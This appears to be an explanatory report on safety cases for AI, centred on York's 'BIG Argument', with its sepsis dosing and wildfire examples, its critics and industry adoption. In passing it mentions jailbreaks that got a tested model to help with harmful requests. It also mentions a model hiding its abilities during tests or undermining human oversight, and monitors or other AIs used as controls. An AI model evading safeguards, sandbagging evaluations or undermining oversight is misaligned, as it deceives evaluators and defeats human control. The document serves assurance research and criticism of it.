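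They say the main gap is the lack of study of the wider work system, and that only ASSIST used a method for it. That seems too strict, because SAM had used FRAM to map the work around infusions in Derby. Sujan had also led ASSIST, so he and his co-authors were singling out his own project.

The reviewers' criticism of other projects is more useful than the count. A team developing fruit-picking robots had listed hazards and scored their severity, but it was unclear whether they had considered the whole system in which pickers and robots would work, so they could have missed hazards that arise from interactions between the two. A team working on AI advice for treating sepsis had followed York's own method for assuring machine learning, but the reviewers thought they should have examined more closely the setting where doctors would use the advice. The reviewers made these judgements after the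 fact and did not test whether a broader analysis would have found more hazards.

Preston and colleagues planned to develop a human-centred assurance framework to fill the gap, starting with requirements drawn from this review and a wider survey of the literature. They wanted it to work with York's existing methods, so that a team assuring a machine-learning model would also have to study the people who use it.

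## The BIG Argument for AI safety cases

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (March 2025) proposes a framework for writing one safety case that covers the model, the system that contains it and its effects on society. The paper is by Ibrahim Habli, Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson, Philippa Ryan, Yan Jia, Sujan and John McDermid, who all worked at York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy.

Habli and colleagues thought that research on AI safety had become fragmented. Some researchers study a narrow technical problem, such as whether a neural network reliably detects pedestrians, while others study whether a very capable model could help someone build a weapon. Habli and colleagues wanted to know how "the whole safety argument" fits together.

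BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded:

- A **balanced** argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy, fairness and people's freedom to decide for themselves. A hospital might make patients safer by filming them all day, for instance, but it would have to justify the loss of privacy.
- An **integrated** argument connects the technical, social and ethical parts, so that a reader can trace a possible injury to a patient down to a decision about how to train the model.
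- A **grounded** argument ties technical measures to established safety practice. An accuracy of 95% means little until someone has worked out what happens in the other 5% of cases.

Several parts of the BIG Argument draw on Sujan's earlier work. The Derby infusion study illustrates how a team should examine existing work before automating any of it. Habli and colleagues cite Sujan and Habli's 2024 editorial for the view that a safety case is a shared way of thinking about safety as well as a document. On human oversight, they cite a 2019 paper that Sujan led. A clinician may be formally in charge of an AI but unable to see how it reached its output, or may work in a hospital where people are afraid to disagree with it. Developers who rely on human oversight as their main safeguard would have to show that neither problem exists.

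### Four linked arguments

"The BIG Argument for AI safety cases" presents its arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which rectangles contain claims, lines lead down to the narrower claims that support them, and circles refer to evidence. Other shapes give the context for a claim or explain how the writer broke it down, and a diamond marks a part not yet developed.

The top-level argument is about ethics and uses a York method called Principles-based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE). It has to show that using the AI is ethically acceptable, with safety as one of several principles. Much of the evidence covers which trade-offs the developers made, why they made them, and whether the people affected, or a regulator representing them, understood and accepted the trade-offs.

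The next argument is about the whole system and follows York's guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments (SACE). Its top claim is that the system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". The team has to show this both within the setting it designed the system for and outside it. It identifies hazards, sets safety requirements to control them, and provides evidence that controls such as backup equipment, monitoring and human oversight are effective. It also has to explain why it believes it has found all the hazards.

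One example is a satellite that uses a neural network to spot wildfires. It could miss a fire, or send firefighters to one that does not exist. The service must therefore detect 95% of the active fires its instrument captures in the area of interest, locate them to within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting. It must also raise no more false alerts than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. A service that meets the 95% requirement could still miss one fire in 20, so the safety case would have to explain why that is acceptable.

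Engineers can also add a monitor that switches to a simpler, conventional function when the AI performs badly. Aircraft designers have used this arrangement for years. It is harder to use with image classifiers, because the monitor usually has no correct answer to compare with the AI's output while the system is running.

The argument for any model built for a single purpose, such as the fire detector, sits below the system argument. It follows York's Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), and its top claim is that the model "satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". The team works through six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It needs evidence that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and that the model still works when conditions change. For example, when researchers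 added haze to test images, different models performed best at different haze levels, so a developer who compared accuracy only on clear images could choose the wrong one.

The last argument covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which developers build without one final use in mind. The top claim is that the model's capabilities "do not cause unacceptable outcomes". For each capability, the team argues either that the model could not cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk, such as training the model to behave in a trustworthy way or having another AI oversee it. Evidence comes from capability tests, independent audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

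Habli and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model that UK and US government institutes tested before its release. The US testers found that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, could make it help with potentially harmful requests. A company using such a model would therefore need other controls, and its safety case would have to show that they were sufficient.

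### From a patient's blood pressure to a training formula

The paper's sepsis example shows most clearly how a clinical hazard can change a model's design. It comes from *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021). Three of that study's five authors later helped write the BIG paper, but Sujan was not one of the five.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. Jia and colleagues adapted an existing AI that learned a dosing policy from past intensive care records. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward. The AI gained 15 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and lost 15 if not. It also received rewards along the way for signs such as better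 organ function.

A team of two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive care consultant then looked for hazards in the planned workflow. One hazard was a sudden change in the vasopressor dose. A sharp rise can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm, and a sharp fall can make blood pressure collapse. The team listed 19 possible causes, including a kinked line and a doctor who accepts bad advice because of automation bias. Five of these causes were in the design or training of the AI.

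To see how often the AI recommended such changes, the researchers found the largest change between consecutive doses for each of 2,160 test patients. They counted a change as large if it was above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (mcg/kg/min). The clinicians had made a large change for 60 patients (3%), while the AI recommended one for 756 (35%).

They retrained the AI with a different set of inputs, removing the time step and adding the change from the previous dose. They also added a penalty to the cost function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

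penalty = λ × max(|dose change| − 0.75, 0)

The engineers choose λ to set how heavily the penalty counts. The AI had five vasopressor levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 mcg/kg/min. If it goes from no drug to the top level, the change is 0.786 and the penalty is λ × (0.786 − 0.75), or 0.036λ. Going from the top level to no drug gets the same penalty, because the penalty depends only on the size of the change. But going from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of only 0.746, so the penalty is zero. With these doses, the penalty applies only to jumps between no drug and the top level, although the jump from 0.04 would hardly be safer.

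After retraining, the AI recommended a large change for 170 patients (8%), less than a quarter of the original number but still nearly three times the clinicians' number. The safety requirement was only that sudden changes should be "close to clinician practice", and Jia and colleagues judged that 8% was close enough. They made both alterations together, so the comparison does not show how much each one helped.

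The test also does not show that patients would do better. The researchers tested the AI on old records, and nobody received the doses it recommended. Those doses would have changed a patient's blood pressure, and the AI might then have recommended something different at the next step. Avoiding large changes could even do harm if the AI became too slow to help a patient whose blood pressure was collapsing. Some of the clinicians' 60 large changes may have been right.

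Jia and colleagues present their method as a way to reduce risk before a pilot study and a clinical trial. They planned for doctors to choose a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation, so that a later study could measure how much the recommendation influenced them. Their safety case covers only one of the six vasopressor hazards in detail.

### Context or capability?

Unlike the team behind the sepsis AI, the developer of a general-purpose model does not know who will use it or what for. In 2024 researchers began to propose safety cases built around what such a model can do. Two papers were especially influential, one by Buhl and colleagues and *Safety Cases* by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024). *Safety Cases* listed 16 arguments that a developer could use, and rated each for how practical it was, how much confidence it could provide and whether it would still work for very powerful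 AI. None got full marks on all three. Monitoring the AI and having it reason in a form that people can inspect were among the best.

It makes sense to start with capabilities because some behaviour would be worrying in any setting, such as a model hiding its abilities during tests or undermining human oversight. Habli and colleagues compare this to what engineers call a common cause failure, where one fault affects many systems at once. If thousands of products will use the same model, it makes sense to look for the fault before any of them adopt it.

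The case for starting with context is that the same output can be harmless in one setting and deadly in another. A wrong number might lower a student's mark or lead a nurse to give an overdose. Habli and colleagues apply this reasoning even to biological weapons. A model that explains how to make one causes harm only if somebody wants to use the information and has the necessary resources, so controls outside the model matter too. This is true, but a developer has little influence over who has access to a laboratory and may be able to act only on the model.

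The BIG Argument combines the two approaches. Developers would first establish, with high confidence, that a model does not behave in ways that would be worrying in any setting. Whoever deploys the model would then assess its safety in their particular setting, and the general-purpose argument would form part of the larger safety case. Other researchers also recognise both kinds of reasoning. The classification in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes claims based on capabilities and claims that hold only under particular constraints.

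A hospital that followed this plan would depend on the developer, since it could hardly test for itself whether a language model hides its abilities. The developer would know little about the hospital's wards. The NHS standards for health IT already divide the work similarly, but often neither side's safety case is on record.

### Objections and replies

The general-purpose argument is the least developed of the four. University of York's summary web page, *The BIG Argument*, lists PRAISE, SACE and AMLAS as components, none of which was made for general-purpose models. For that part, Habli and colleagues adapted the structure proposed by Clymer and colleagues. They acknowledge that research on such arguments is at an early stage and has not had independent scrutiny. The paper's description of itself as "a step towards unifying" different concerns about AI is more accurate than the title of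 the university's announcement, *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*.

Full case studies are also lacking. The wildfire detector, the sepsis AI and the infusion study come from separate projects, and each illustrates a part of the argument. They do not show whether one team could complete all four parts for one product, how long it would take or whether anyone would read the result. "The BIG Argument for AI safety cases" calls for case studies of real AI systems in different fields.

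In a later paper from York, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the capability-based approach more sharply. They object that it concentrates on a developer's decision whether to release a model. The developer tests the finished model, finds no serious problem and argues that it is safe. Safety engineers in other industries, such as aviation, would not accept test results alone. They expect evidence from the whole life of a system, starting with its design.

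Feakins and colleagues add that supporters of safety cases for AI often point to their use in nuclear power and aviation. If AI developers use the name without the methods, that history gives no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI. This is a fair point, although the evidence that safety cases work in those industries is thin.

Clymer and colleagues said they were focusing on deployment decisions, and that others could adapt their framework to training decisions. Feakins and colleagues accept that some later work covers earlier stages of development, but say it does so in little detail.

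Habli is an author of both York papers, so *Clear, Compelling Arguments* is not an independent defence of BIG. Some of the paper's criticism also applies to BIG's general-purpose argument, which relies heavily on testing a model that already exists. Habli and colleagues had conceded in 2025 that designing for safety from the start may be among the hardest things to achieve with the most advanced models, because of how companies develop them. They suggested concentrating on the safe design of products that use these models.

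Critics outside York doubt that safety cases are the right tool. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should instead concentrate on collecting evidence and publish reports on the risks. A company that has to argue that its model is safe does have a reason to play down evidence that it is not. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case brings together evidence about risk throughout development, which is much of what Greenblatt wants. Greenblatt's concern, though, is how a company under commercial pressure would write a safety case, and their reply only describes how one should work.

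Bowen and colleagues, who also work on AI safety, make a related objection. They understood British defence rules from 1997 to mean that a developer needs one compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues question this reading, since British defence organisations are supposed to manage the safety of equipment until they retire it. The Nimrod review shows that they have not always done this well.

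### What AI companies do with safety cases

Citations by other researchers are the clearest sign of the BIG Argument's influence since 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cited it in the November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an assessment with advisers from 30 countries, though McDermid, one of BIG's authors, was a senior adviser to that report. A citation also does not show that anyone has used the method on a real product.

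AI companies had begun to use safety cases before BIG. Anthropic had published preliminary examples, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their policies for managing severe risks. Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 12 companies had published or announced such policies by November 2025. Several leading developers mentioned safety cases in their policies, and some used safety cases or similar analyses to justify their safeguards when a model reached a specified level of dangerous capability. But Bengio and colleagues described adoption as limited and said experts disagreed about whether safety cases suit general-purpose AI.

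It is also unclear how much these documents change what companies do. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported how they manage AI risks. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their written controls matched what happened in practice. Other researchers found that even leading companies often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. Without one, an incident could disprove an assumption in a company's safety case and the company might never correct it. These findings describe practice in late 2025 and may not apply to every company a year later, because companies revise their policies often.

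### Risks that are hard to define in advance

To write a BIG safety case, a team must describe where it will use an AI and what could go wrong there. In 2024, Sujan doubted that this kind of risk assessment would work for the societal and existential risks of future AI. He told the Centre for Assuring Autonomy that present methods are probably not well suited to assessing and managing societal risks, because nobody knows what future systems, or the society and politics around them, will look like. He wanted new ways of thinking about risk, assurance that organisations can respond when circumstances change, and more responsive regulation.

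Sujan also said that lay people need to be consulted and "have a say". Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail, but they have no special authority to decide how much uncertainty a society should accept in return for AI's benefits. The ethics part of the BIG Argument allows for public involvement, since the people affected by a trade-off, or their representatives, should be able to understand and accept it. In a hospital, those people might include patients and nurses. It is much harder to say who should represent the public when a risk could affect everyone, and Sujan did not suggest how to decide.
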